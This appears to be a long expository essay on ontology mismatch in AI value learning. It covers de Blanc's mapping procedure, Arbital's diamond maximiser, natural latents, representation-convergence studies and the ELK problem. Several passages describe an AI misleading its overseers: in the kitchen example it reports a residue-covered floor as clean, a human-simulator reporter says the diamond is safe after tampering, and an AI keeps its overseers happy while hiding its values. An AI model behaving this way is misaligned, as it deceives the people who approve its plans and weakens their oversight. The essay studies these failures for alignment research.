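| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. With the graded goal, the probabilities also give the middle square a sensible value, between those of its neighbours. A map that matched each new square to a single old one would have given two neighbouring squares the same value.

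The old model has four squares and the new one has five, so the translation loses information. If the agent moves right from new square 2, the new model puts it on square 3. In the old model, the agent moves from square 2 to square 3, which φ⁻¹ translates into new square 3 with probability 0.283 and new square 4 with probability 0.715. That mismatch alone adds ln(1/0.283), or about 1.26, to the total. De Blanc observes that translating from the new model to the old and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle square is recovered with a probability of only 0.276. The loss does no harm here because the goal concerns only the right end.

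De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it covers only this class of models and isn't computationally tractable for large ones. Even the corridor example had several local optima, or solutions that no small change could improve. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and changes to the agent's sensors or motors. The last question matters when O₀ belongs to a person and O₁ to an AI, since the two rarely have the same sensors.

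In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one early reader thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was at least premature. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. De Blanc partly addresses this in the paper by treating each model's own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as approximations, then adding up the mismatches in both directions. But he gives no reason to think that minimising this total preserves what the agent cares about.

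It is also debatable whether an agent needs to search for a map at all. Physicists who adopted special relativity didn't, because the theory itself explained how velocities in the old sense relate to velocities in the new one. An agent that revises its own model can often keep a record of how the old version relates to the new one. An AI that has learned its own model from data and the owner's model from her behaviour has no such record, because neither model was developed from the other.

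### A perfect map that loses the residue

For the kitchen floor, the owner's model has the states "unwashed", "1.0 clean" and "0.8 clean". The AI's has "unwashed", "sprayed, with residue" and "scrubbed". The two models match in which state each action leads to and how the floor will look afterwards, so they have the same structure. Mapping the sprayed floor to "1.0 clean" and the scrubbed floor to "0.8 clean" makes every term of de Blanc's sum zero. Spraying then scores 1.0 and scrubbing 0.8, so the AI sprays regardless of the value of w. The procedure doesn't use the names of states, so the word "residue" in the AI's model has no effect on the mapping.

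If the AI can also spray the floor and then rinse it, its model has two states with cleanliness 1.0, one with residue and one without. Her model has only one, so both map to "1.0 clean" and score 1.0. The AI would be indifferent to rinsing, and would skip it if it took any effort. A map can therefore preserve all of her predictions about what she will see and still lose information that matters.

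A probabilistic map could in principle do better. Suppose φ treats residue as a kind of dirt and maps the sprayed floor to "1.0 clean" with probability q and otherwise to "unwashed", which is worth 0. Spraying then scores q, and the AI scrubs if q is below 0.8. But the sprayed floor never looks unwashed to her, so matching predictions gives no reason to set q below 1. Somebody would have to choose q by judging how bad residue is, which is what the AI was supposed to learn.

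As with the drain cleaner, the AI does better if its model includes the toddler as well as the floor. Suppose it predicts that the residue will make the child ill, and φ maps that illness to the owner's state for an ill child. If she values an ill child on a spotless floor at 0.0, the AI scrubs. The map still fails when the harm never affects anything she has a concept for.

De Blanc's procedure might not find this better map, because it rewards agreement between the models and her model is wrong about the spray. In the simplest version, each action has the same result whatever the starting state. The AI's model predicts an ill child after spraying, and hers predicts a healthy one. Suppose φ translates the ill child into her state "clean floor, healthy child" with probability a, and into "ill child" with probability 1 − a. Matching what she would observe adds −log(1 − a) to the sum, which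 favours the correct translation. Matching her predictions about spraying adds −log a for each of the n states in her model, because she expects a healthy child whichever state she starts from. The sum is smallest when a is n/(n + 1). With nine states, φ translates the ill child as healthy with probability 0.9, so spraying scores 0.9 and the AI sprays.

De Blanc designed the procedure for two models that are both close to reality, and hence to each other, so this isn't quite a fair use of it. But a value learner needs a map most where the human's predictions are bad. The table compares the options when w is −1 and the harm is the child's illness.

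| How the AI plans | What it does | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the owner | Sprays 73% of the time | about 0.2 |
| Follows her model's ratings | Sprays | 0.0 |
| Maps only the floor | Sprays | 0.0 |
| Maps the child's illness correctly | Scrubs | 0.8 |

Imitation beats two of the more ambitious methods, but only because the owner is inconsistent.

### Diamonds after a change of physics

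A goal may be hard to carry from one model to another even if it is defined more precisely than "clean". *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power and the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as in Soares's example. The agent's designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or how to find diamonds in the agent's model.

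The article starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. A program that predicts well may contain a detailed model of the world. But the designers know only that its outputs predict what the agent's webcam will record. There is no general way to extract the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. If the designers rewarded the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds, it would arrange for the webcam to show it pictures.

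The designers might allow only hypotheses in a format they can read. In Arbital's version, called AIXI-atomic, every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms. A carbon atom is an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, so the designers can define the goal precisely, with a utility function that counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of the same type.

The real universe doesn't consist of classical atoms, though, and this agent can't form the hypothesis that atoms have nuclei. When its experiments show quantum effects, the simplest explanation available to it is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe it believes is outside the computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do to our universe.

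In Soares's version of the diamond example, the system does adopt nuclear physics, but its goal then refers to nothing in the new model. The two failures have the same effect. Arbital points out that an agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that thinks such universes are possible but values everything in them equally.

A sensible agent would decide that carbon had always been nuclei with six protons, and count those. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That claim is slightly too strong, because de Blanc's procedure is a candidate for small finite models, but nobody could run it on two theories of physics.

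Rebinding can also settle moral questions without anyone noticing. Arbital compares the status of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, with that of chimpanzees. Suppose an AI replaces the concept "person" with a description in terms of brain regions and mental abilities. Chimpanzees have some of those abilities and lack others, such as recursive language, so the new description implies how much chimpanzees matter.

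This problem can arise without new physics. A practical AI would model the world at several levels at once, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found a new theory of what they consist of. According to Arbital, no formalism exists for reasoning with such multi-level models, even given infinite computing power. A map that only groups detailed states into coarser ones may also be unsuited to much of what people know. For example, people don't represent a dog in terms of physical data and the laws of physics, even though facts about the dog follow from them.

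Arbital suggests two starting points. Designers could restrict the AI to a language of objects and causes in which its categories are legible, then search its model for something that fits a description of carbon, repeating the search each time the model changes. Or they could define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. When several things fit, the AI should ask its programmers rather than average over the candidates. Even this can fail, because the AI also has to recognise its programmers. If its definition of a programmer mentions fundamental carbon atoms, it will find no programmers to ask once it learns that carbon atoms aren't fundamental.

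The diamond example involves a change in the level of detail, and other changes may need different methods. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers problems of very different difficulty. In some, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. A pointing finger is harmless in one culture and very insulting in another, and a more detailed model of the finger won't show which. In another of Pärnpuu's examples, a system has to locate a sister who turns out not to exist, so it is in the same position as an AI asked to please ghosts.

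### How reliable the map must be

A map good enough for a powerful AI would have to handle much more abstract concepts than diamonds. People want to stay in control of their own lives, for instance. If an AI manipulates somebody into approving its plans, φ should map that outcome to a state in which she has little autonomy. But autonomy may not correspond to anything useful for predicting the world. If it doesn't, a procedure that looks for maps by comparing predictions won't necessarily preserve it.

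The map also has to be right almost everywhere. A translation that is wrong about one outcome in a million would be fine for describing typical outcomes, but an AI that maximises U_AI picks the highest-scoring outcome rather than a typical one. If φ makes one plan in a million look better than any good plan, and the AI compares ten million plans, about ten of them will be such plans and the AI will choose one.

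Having the owner inspect plans first gives only limited protection. If she uses her own model to predict the consequences, she will miss whatever that model leaves out. If the AI predicts them and translates them for her, she will see a more accurate forecast, and she may notice that the AI has misunderstood what she wants. But the AI translates with the same φ it used to make the plan, so if φ maps the sprayed floor to a clean one, the AI will tell her that the floor is clean.

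Small errors may be the most dangerous because they are harder to notice. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *ontological crisis* notes that some changes in an AI's preferences might be detected and safely fixed, while others go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Completely scrambled values would probably produce bizarre behaviour, whereas a slightly noisy version of the old utility function would look normal for much longer. But even bizarre values might not show, because an AI about as clever as its overseers would have a reason to keep its overseers happy whatever it wanted.

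An AI might at least know that its map φ is uncertain. It would then also be uncertain about U_AI, and would need a rule for choosing plans under that uncertainty, such as picking the plan whose worst case is least bad.

### Whether an AI can do without the map

Some alignment researchers think the ontological crisis is partly an illusion. An agent whose beliefs and utility function share one ontology never abandons that ontology. If the ontology is expressive enough, the agent explains new evidence in the old terms, as AIXI-atomic does with its giant computer. Otherwise, the agent gets more and more confused. In both cases, it has nothing to translate because its utility function still applies.

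This is correct about such an agent, but it doesn't help the designers, because the agent no longer pursues the goal they intended. It doesn't help a value learner either, because the owner's utility function and the AI's predictions belong to two different minds, which can't share an ontology from the start.

A related objection, in the comments on Arbital's article, is that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. The example leads people to write the goal directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees won't work for real values. An AI that had learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same learning process under a new theory of physics, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust on their own.

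That seems right for concepts with plenty of clear examples. Chatbots don't lose the concept of a dog when they learn some biology. But relearning "clean" in a model that includes residue would use the owner's old judgements, which don't determine whether a floor with residue counts as clean.

A more general objection is that the map isn't worth studying separately, since any method that correctly models human error will also cover differences in ontology. In the kitchen example, we can say that the owner's values are about floors as she conceives of them, and that the AI has to translate. We can equally say that her values already include residue at w = −1, but that she is systematically biased towards rating floors as if they had none. Both descriptions predict the same ratings, so a complete theory of her biases would contain the translation.

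Defenders of work on the map mostly accept this, but they reply that simpler maps would still be useful, for example in an AI that only carries out concrete physical tasks. They add that nobody has a promising direct way to separate a person's values from her errors. Also, once researchers have a reliable translation, they may not need the theory of her biases, because they could use the translation to have the AI tell people what it knows.

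The critics agree that separating values from errors looks hopeless, but they conclude that designers should avoid any method that depends on doing so. If the problem is badly posed, no progress on ontologies will solve it. The critics prefer methods that rely only on predicted human behaviour, such as imitating people or choosing actions that a person would approve of. These methods need neither φ nor a definition of autonomy. People regularly refuse offers that would reduce their control over their lives, and an accurate model of their behaviour will predict those refusals.

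This works as long as the AI faces choices like those in its data. To judge plans that no human would have thought of, the model must extend what it learned to a new kind of case without any examples. Both sides of the argument came to agree that the underlying question was whether it could do this. The critics, too, were pessimistic, but thought that researchers should study the question directly and find out when models can do this.

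Methods based on behaviour perform well only if people can develop world models about as good as the AI's, perhaps with its help. If a person's model leaves out an outcome, her behaviour becomes a good guide to it only after somebody has improved the model. For example, the owner would have to learn about the residue before an AI imitating her would stop spraying.

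## Whether human concepts survive in a richer model

An ontology map can translate a state of the AI's model into "clean floor" or "ill child" only if the AI's model contains something that corresponds to those concepts. De Blanc's procedure looks for the best map between two models, but even the best map may translate badly. It would help to know in advance which human concepts have a counterpart in a model that predicts better than a human's.

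According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts survive in a richer model. John Wentworth explained the hypothesis in a 2022 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, in the episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary that leaves out most of the detail. The hypothesis has three parts. First, many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same abstractions if they are under pressure to do well in our world. Second, these are mostly the abstractions that humans use. Third, they consist of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but to someone across the room, little matters beyond the six numbers that give its position and orientation.

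If this is right, value learning becomes much easier. People care mostly about things like trees and windows, so a learner that could identify the natural abstractions could ignore nearly all the value functions it would otherwise have to consider.

Wentworth's favourite evidence is that babies learn words from one or two examples. By his estimate, someone who learned "apple" purely by sorting one-megabyte files would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. Babies must therefore start with a short list of things a word might mean. This is good evidence about humans, but humans have similar brains, so it is weaker evidence about AIs.

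The hypothesis allows for some human concepts that match no natural category. Wentworth doesn't think the old classification of whales as fish is an example, because whales resemble fish in shape and other mammals in ancestry, and natural categories can overlap. He thinks a better sign of a bad concept is that people who use the word keep confusing one another. People rarely confuse one another when they use the word "tree", but it's less clear that this is true of "fairness" or "dignity".

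### Two agents with different latent variables

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a narrower result about when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's model. They call the agents Alice and Bob, and for value learning, Alice can be the human and Bob the AI.

Alice and Bob both predict two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements of the same object at two places. Their models, M_A and M_B, give the same predictions:

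P[X₁, X₂ | M_A] = P[X₁, X₂ | M_B].

Alice and Bob explain the same observables with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Alice wants a guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever latent Bob uses. Anyone who knew the value of Λ_B could then in principle work out the value of Λ_A, and the function would serve as an ontology map for the concept that Λ_A represents.

The theorem uses two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the observables have in common, so that they are independent once we know it:

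P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

It satisfies redundancy if either observable is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. We can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one chunk from the exact motions of those in a distant chunk.

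Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy and is therefore a natural latent.

The "if" part has a short proof when the conditions hold exactly. Given Bob's latent Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ_A, so Λ_A is independent of itself given Λ_B. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so Λ_A has a single value for each value of Λ_B.

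For the "only if" part, suppose that Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁ it can no longer vary with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could just as well have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which means she can work it out from either observable alone.

The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob may form his concepts in arbitrarily strange ways. If we knew more about how an AI forms its concepts, we might be able to show that some concepts translate without meeting this condition.

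Real concepts will meet the conditions only roughly. To measure how roughly, Wentworth and Lorell use entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If Bob's latent fails mediation by at most ε_med bits, and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Small failures of the conditions therefore cause only small failures of translation, at least on average.

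### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Before the first flip, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The two batches are the observables, and they share about 3.9 bits of information, because if one batch has 900 heads, the other will probably have about 900 too.

The table shows whether each of three possible latents meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the 0.058 figure, and the other figures are approximations from the same assumptions.

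| Latent | Information the batches still share once we know it (mediation) | Uncertainty about it after seeing one batch (redundancy) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | 0 bits | unlimited |
| The bias to the nearest tenth | about 0.9 bits | about 0.3 bits |
| Whether the first batch had more heads or more tails | about 2.9 bits | 0 bits from the first batch, 0.058 bits from the second |

The exact bias satisfies mediation perfectly but fails redundancy, since no number of flips can determine it exactly. Rounding it to a tenth makes it much easier to recover from a single batch, but the batches still share a little information about where the bias lies within that tenth. The more common side is almost perfectly redundant, and the second batch leaves real doubt about it only when the coin is nearly fair. But knowing the more common side leaves most of the shared information unexplained, because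 it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 90% of the time.

Suppose Alice thinks only about which side was more common, while Bob thinks about the exact bias. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.12 bits (twice 0.058) of uncertainty about Alice's. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

Alice's concept translates well here even though it is far from satisfying mediation, because the proof assumes only that Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation. This is good news for value learning, since a crude human concept can still have a counterpart in the AI's model, as long as several parts of the world each reveal it.

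### What the theorem gives a value learner

In the kitchen example, let X₁ and X₂ be the appearance of the left and right halves of the floor. The AI cleans the whole floor the same way, so the owner can tell from either half how clean it is. Once she knows that, she can't learn anything about the streaks on one half from the streaks on the other. Cleanliness is therefore roughly a natural latent. The AI's latent combines cleanliness and residue, and it also accounts for everything the two halves have in common. By the theorem, her concept is therefore a function of the AI's, one that ignores the residue.

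The AI sprayed in the previous section because it used this map. The guarantee covers only the owner's old concept, so it doesn't constrain w, the value of the residue.

There is no guarantee in the other direction, from the owner's concepts to residue, because residue isn't visible in the appearance of each half of the floor. A chemical test would reveal it, but if we add the test results to the observables, the owner and the AI no longer make the same predictions, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem covers the parts of the world where the human already predicts as well as the AI, but a value learner mostly needs help with the other parts.

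A natural latent can also stop being one, because mediation and redundancy are properties of a probability distribution, and technology can change the distribution. Before ventilators, for example, either heartbeat or brain activity was enough to tell whether somebody was dead. An AI that searches for unusual plans is especially likely to create situations in which the usual signs of something no longer agree.

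The concepts people value may not correspond to natural latents, which don't always exist. An exact natural latent requires a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either of two observables and that accounts for everything else they share. Autonomy might roughly qualify in ordinary life, where we can learn about it from what a person says and from the options she has. But a skilfully manipulated person may say that she is free when her options suggest otherwise. Redundancy then fails in the cases where the AI most needs the concept of autonomy.

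Sam Eisenstat's related theory of condensation also tries to show that the structure of data limits how anyone can sensibly describe it. *Elementary Condensation* summarises the claim as saying that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on what its concepts are. The theory also starts from agreement on a few given variables, which according to *Condensation and Relevance* might be the readings of scientific instruments. It therefore has the same difficulty with observations that only the AI can predict.

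### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Wentworth thinks the natural abstraction hypothesis explains most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI alignment. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he guesses that Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to have ontologies fundamentally alien to ours, at least in the places that matter.

Wentworth argues that if that is right, nearly every technical approach to alignment fails. An AI can't reliably follow instructions if its model cannot represent what the words mean. If it cares about "humans", it cares about its own concept of them, and may replace us with something that takes fewer resources and fits the concept equally well. Researchers who look inside the AI for human concepts will find only rough correlations that fail in new situations. The result is the same in a less extreme version,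 where a faithful translation exists but is too long in the AI's internal language for anyone to specify precisely enough. Wentworth considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable in such a world, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at perhaps 10–20%.

In the comments, Yudkowsky takes a less sweeping view than the one Wentworth attributes to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more divergence from human concepts in concepts about possible actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. An example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI might have nothing like human effort and instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky says that human values and corrigibility, the willingness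 to accept correction, are also heavily reflective.

If he is right, "clean" and "ill" would translate more easily than "free" or "worthwhile". One commenter supports this by pointing out that much of what people want concerns their own experiences and control over their futures. A robot whose only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world needs such concepts much less.

Other commenters reply that a concept can depend on human minds without the AI needing a similar mind. A biologist can describe what an animal values without sharing its values. Lucius Bushnaq argues that an AI that predicts people well will probably represent their values explicitly, including the values they try and fail to put into words. In his analogy, someone predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem does better if she knows the right answer.

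This reply seems strong for values that affect what people say and do, including how they react when they learn about a hazard. It is weaker for hazards that no human has ever understood.

Yudkowsky also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at a concept, even if the AI's model contains it. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it reliably either.

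### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can check whether separately trained neural networks learn similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

Two networks rarely represent an input with the same set of numbers, so researchers compare how each network relates inputs to one another. One method finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many are the same. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs.

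Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike. With the similarity measure CKA, the score for unrelated representations rises as networks use more numbers per input. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their images, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced.

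Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that more capable networks are more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

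*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement goes beyond close neighbours. For the same number of model pairs, the researchers linked all 1,024 items in each network into a tree with the smallest total length, then counted the links that each pair's two trees shared. This measure of large-scale structure also tended to rise with capability, and it ranked the pairs almost exactly as shared neighbours did (a rank correlation of 0.968).

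Distances matched much less well. You et al. reduced the credit for a shared neighbour or link when the two networks disagreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement cut the credit to about 0.4, the scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for links. When a 1% disagreement cut the credit by the same amount, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. Stricter scoring was bound to lower the scores, so it is more informative that the advantage of capable models also faded as the scoring became stricter.

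Agreement about neighbours is useful to a value learner but may not be enough. Two models could agree that a floor with a trace of residue is more like a heavily contaminated floor than a garden path, yet disagree about how much the two floors differ. The size of that difference can determine whether the AI should spray.

Usama and Chang (2026) give more reasons for doubt in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average similarity of the models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 in the layers before the point where a simple test could first detect whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the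 opposite pattern. If convergence came from representing reality correctly, we would expect the models to be most alike where they succeed.

These figures don't include Gröger and colleagues' correction, and Usama and Chang's controls suggest that the correction matters. Networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored 0.612. A high CKA score alone therefore doesn't show that two networks share a concept. Inflated scores don't easily explain the sharp drop between early and late layers, but part of the drop may arise because late layers prepare each model's output, and these models divide text into different units.

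*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from philosophy. It argues that similarity scores may mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation, and that a stronger test would look at how a network uses its representations in a task. Even *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

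The most serious objection is that the networks in these studies learned mostly from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. Their agreement could reflect either the structure of the world or merely the human habits in their data. If it reflects those habits, a future AI that learns mainly from its own experiments might not share it. The studies also provide little evidence about planning. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions, the kind a value learner needs.

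Two networks can also agree with each other when neither agrees with a person. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, compared models with people more directly. They collected people's judgements of how similar actions were, and their ratings of the same actions for qualities such as honesty and fairness. They then gave learning agents fixed similarity judgements taken from different language models. In the basic set-up, an agent chose one of ten actions at each step, received a score based on human ratings, and used the similarities to estimate the value of actions it hadn't tried. Agents with more human-like similarity judgements learned the values faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning.

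An earlier simulation in the same paper is less convincing, because the best agent's similarities came directly from the values it had to learn. Wynn and colleagues also analysed some simplified cases mathematically. In those cases, mistakes about how new actions resemble old ones did more damage than equally large mistakes about how the old ones resemble each other. When an outcome involves something the person has no concept for, she can't supply the similarity judgements that would correct the first kind of mistake.

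## Getting the AI to report what it knows in human terms

An AI's model may contain good counterparts to "clean floor" and "ill child", but somebody has to find them among millions of numbers. Designers could train the AI to answer the owner's questions and hope that it learns the ontology map to answer them, instead of writing the map down themselves. The owner could then ask about a plan before she approves it.

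Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, including facts that its ordinary output doesn't show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The AI's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they like best.

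Some of those actions swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera an old recording, and the resulting video looks perfect. But to forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Designers could therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state, and ask it whether the diamond is still there.

### Two reporters with the same training score

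In the formal setting behind ELK, the human and the AI have different world models but share their observations. The human's model contains a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that maps each history to what she would observe. The AI's model has its own S′, P′ and O′. O and O′ both output the same kind of observation, such as a video ω. Let Answer(q, p) be the right answer to question q for someone with beliefs p about the histories in S.

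Designers want a direct translator. This reporter uses the AI's model to work out what happened, converts the result with an ontology map φ, and answers from that:

Answer(q, φ(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

They may get a human simulator instead. It works out what the human would believe if she saw the video, and answers from that:

Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

If the camera is playing an old recording, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The simulator would also miss the hidden genocide in Wentworth's example. Training may produce the simulator even though nobody would choose it to guard a diamond.

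The obvious way to train a reporter, using questions that people can answer with confidence, does not favor the translator over the simulator. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy and easy to spot. What the human believes would then be true, and both reporters would get every answer right. Mistakes in the labels would favor the simulator. If people get 100 out of 10,000 labels wrong in ways that a network can predict, the simulator can match every label, while the translator disagrees with the 100 wrong ones.

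### Looking for data that the simulator would get wrong

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to collect better labels. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to fool an observer, and the operator supplies the labels. Suppose people could discover a hundred weaknesses in the camera, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't check. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer. But a more thorough reporter could check all hundred weaknesses using only human concepts, and its answers would match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

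AI assistants might teach the operator such facts. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even when they assume that the assistants are honest and good at science. Training a network to predict may produce some knowledge with far fewer resources than any research that people could follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Whatever resources are available, the predictor may then have learned things that the best-taught operator doesn't know, and a reporter that simulates that operator will fit all the labels.

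Designers could skip the explanations and search directly for the change to the human's world model that most improves her predictions. This approach, called imitative generalisation, could close the gap in predictive power. But the model that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", or the word may refer to something different in it. Someone who adopted that model could forecast the video perfectly but would again need an ontology map to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

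Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, even an unlikely one, because they want a strategy that works however capable AIs become. Their counterexamples don't show that the strategies would fail on real networks, and some of the strategies may well help in practice.

### Penalties that might favour the translator

If the data can't separate the two reporters, training might still select the translator for another reason, such as simplicity. The simulator has to include a description of the human's model, and the translator has to include φ. As AIs improve, φ will probably have to translate more and more, while the human's model stays the same size. Suppose the human's model takes 20 million bits to describe, and φ takes 5 million for a small AI and 50 million for a large one. A penalty on complexity would then select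 the translator in the small AI and the simulator in the large one, so success with the small AI wouldn't show that the penalty works for the large one.

The translator might make up for some of its added description length. The AI's model and φ together imply most of the human's model, so a system that had to represent the human anyway could use φ as part of that description. But people presumably form their world models by looking for simple ones that predict everyday life well, so describing the human's model directly may still be shorter.

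A penalty on computation seems more promising, because the simulator has to infer the causes of what a video shows, whereas the translator can use the causes that the predictor has already inferred. But the simulator only has to infer them as well as a person would, and translating from an enormous model could take more computation than that.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK report, offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022. Its call for entries, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, lists arbitrarily severe ontology mismatches among the features that make the problem hard. *ELK prize results* reports that the centre received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Most of the centre's counterexamples to the main families of proposals start from a case where simulating the human is much simpler and faster than translating.

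| What training would reward | Why the translator should do better | How a simulator could match it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that vary with the predictor's state | It can tell a real diamond from a fake that looks the same on video | It uses the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the histories that the human would think possible |
| Being no help in predicting the human | It doesn't contain a model of what she would believe | It scrambles its model of her so that nobody can reuse it |
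| Answers that help another AI with some task | True answers carry useful information | It hides information in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check |
| Using few of the predictor's internal numbers | It can go straight to the numbers about the diamond | Fewer numbers may be enough to tell what she will believe than what is true |
| Answering from a compressed state that no longer reveals the video | It doesn't need the video | The compression step simulates her and keeps only her beliefs |

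The Alignment Research Center isn't sure the trick in the last row is computationally feasible. It expects the best compression in practice to resemble direct translation in some places and human imitation in others. A real reporter might then be honest about most things and wrong about a few, which would make it harder to detect than a pure simulator.

Designers could also penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes a little, since a simulator's answers can change abruptly. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. Raising it takes a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and less each time until the screen goes up between two frames. The translator's answer is always that the diamond is gone. The simulator gives the same answer until the screen goes up too fast to see, then switches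 to answering that the diamond is safe. However, the predictor may store facts in something like sentences, where inserting "not" reverses a fact but barely changes the internal state. In that case the honest translator's answers would also change abruptly, and the penalty would apply to it too.

### Whether a safe reporter could come from narrow data

There is also an argument that no automatic method could find a trustworthy reporter from a limited set of human answers. Suppose a method takes a predictor that does the relevant computation and people's answers to yes-or-no questions about a finite number of easy cases, and returns a reporter. To be safe, the reporter must never say yes when the true answer is no. Always saying no would meet that condition, so a useful reporter must also say yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

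Since every yes is correct, designers can add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. They can keep all the reporters and accept a yes from any of them. If a suitable predictor always exists while some cases remain, the process runs out of cases to add only once it has covered them all. This suggests that a method that generalises safely by even one case might generalise a very long way, although the process could also go on adding cases forever and still miss some.

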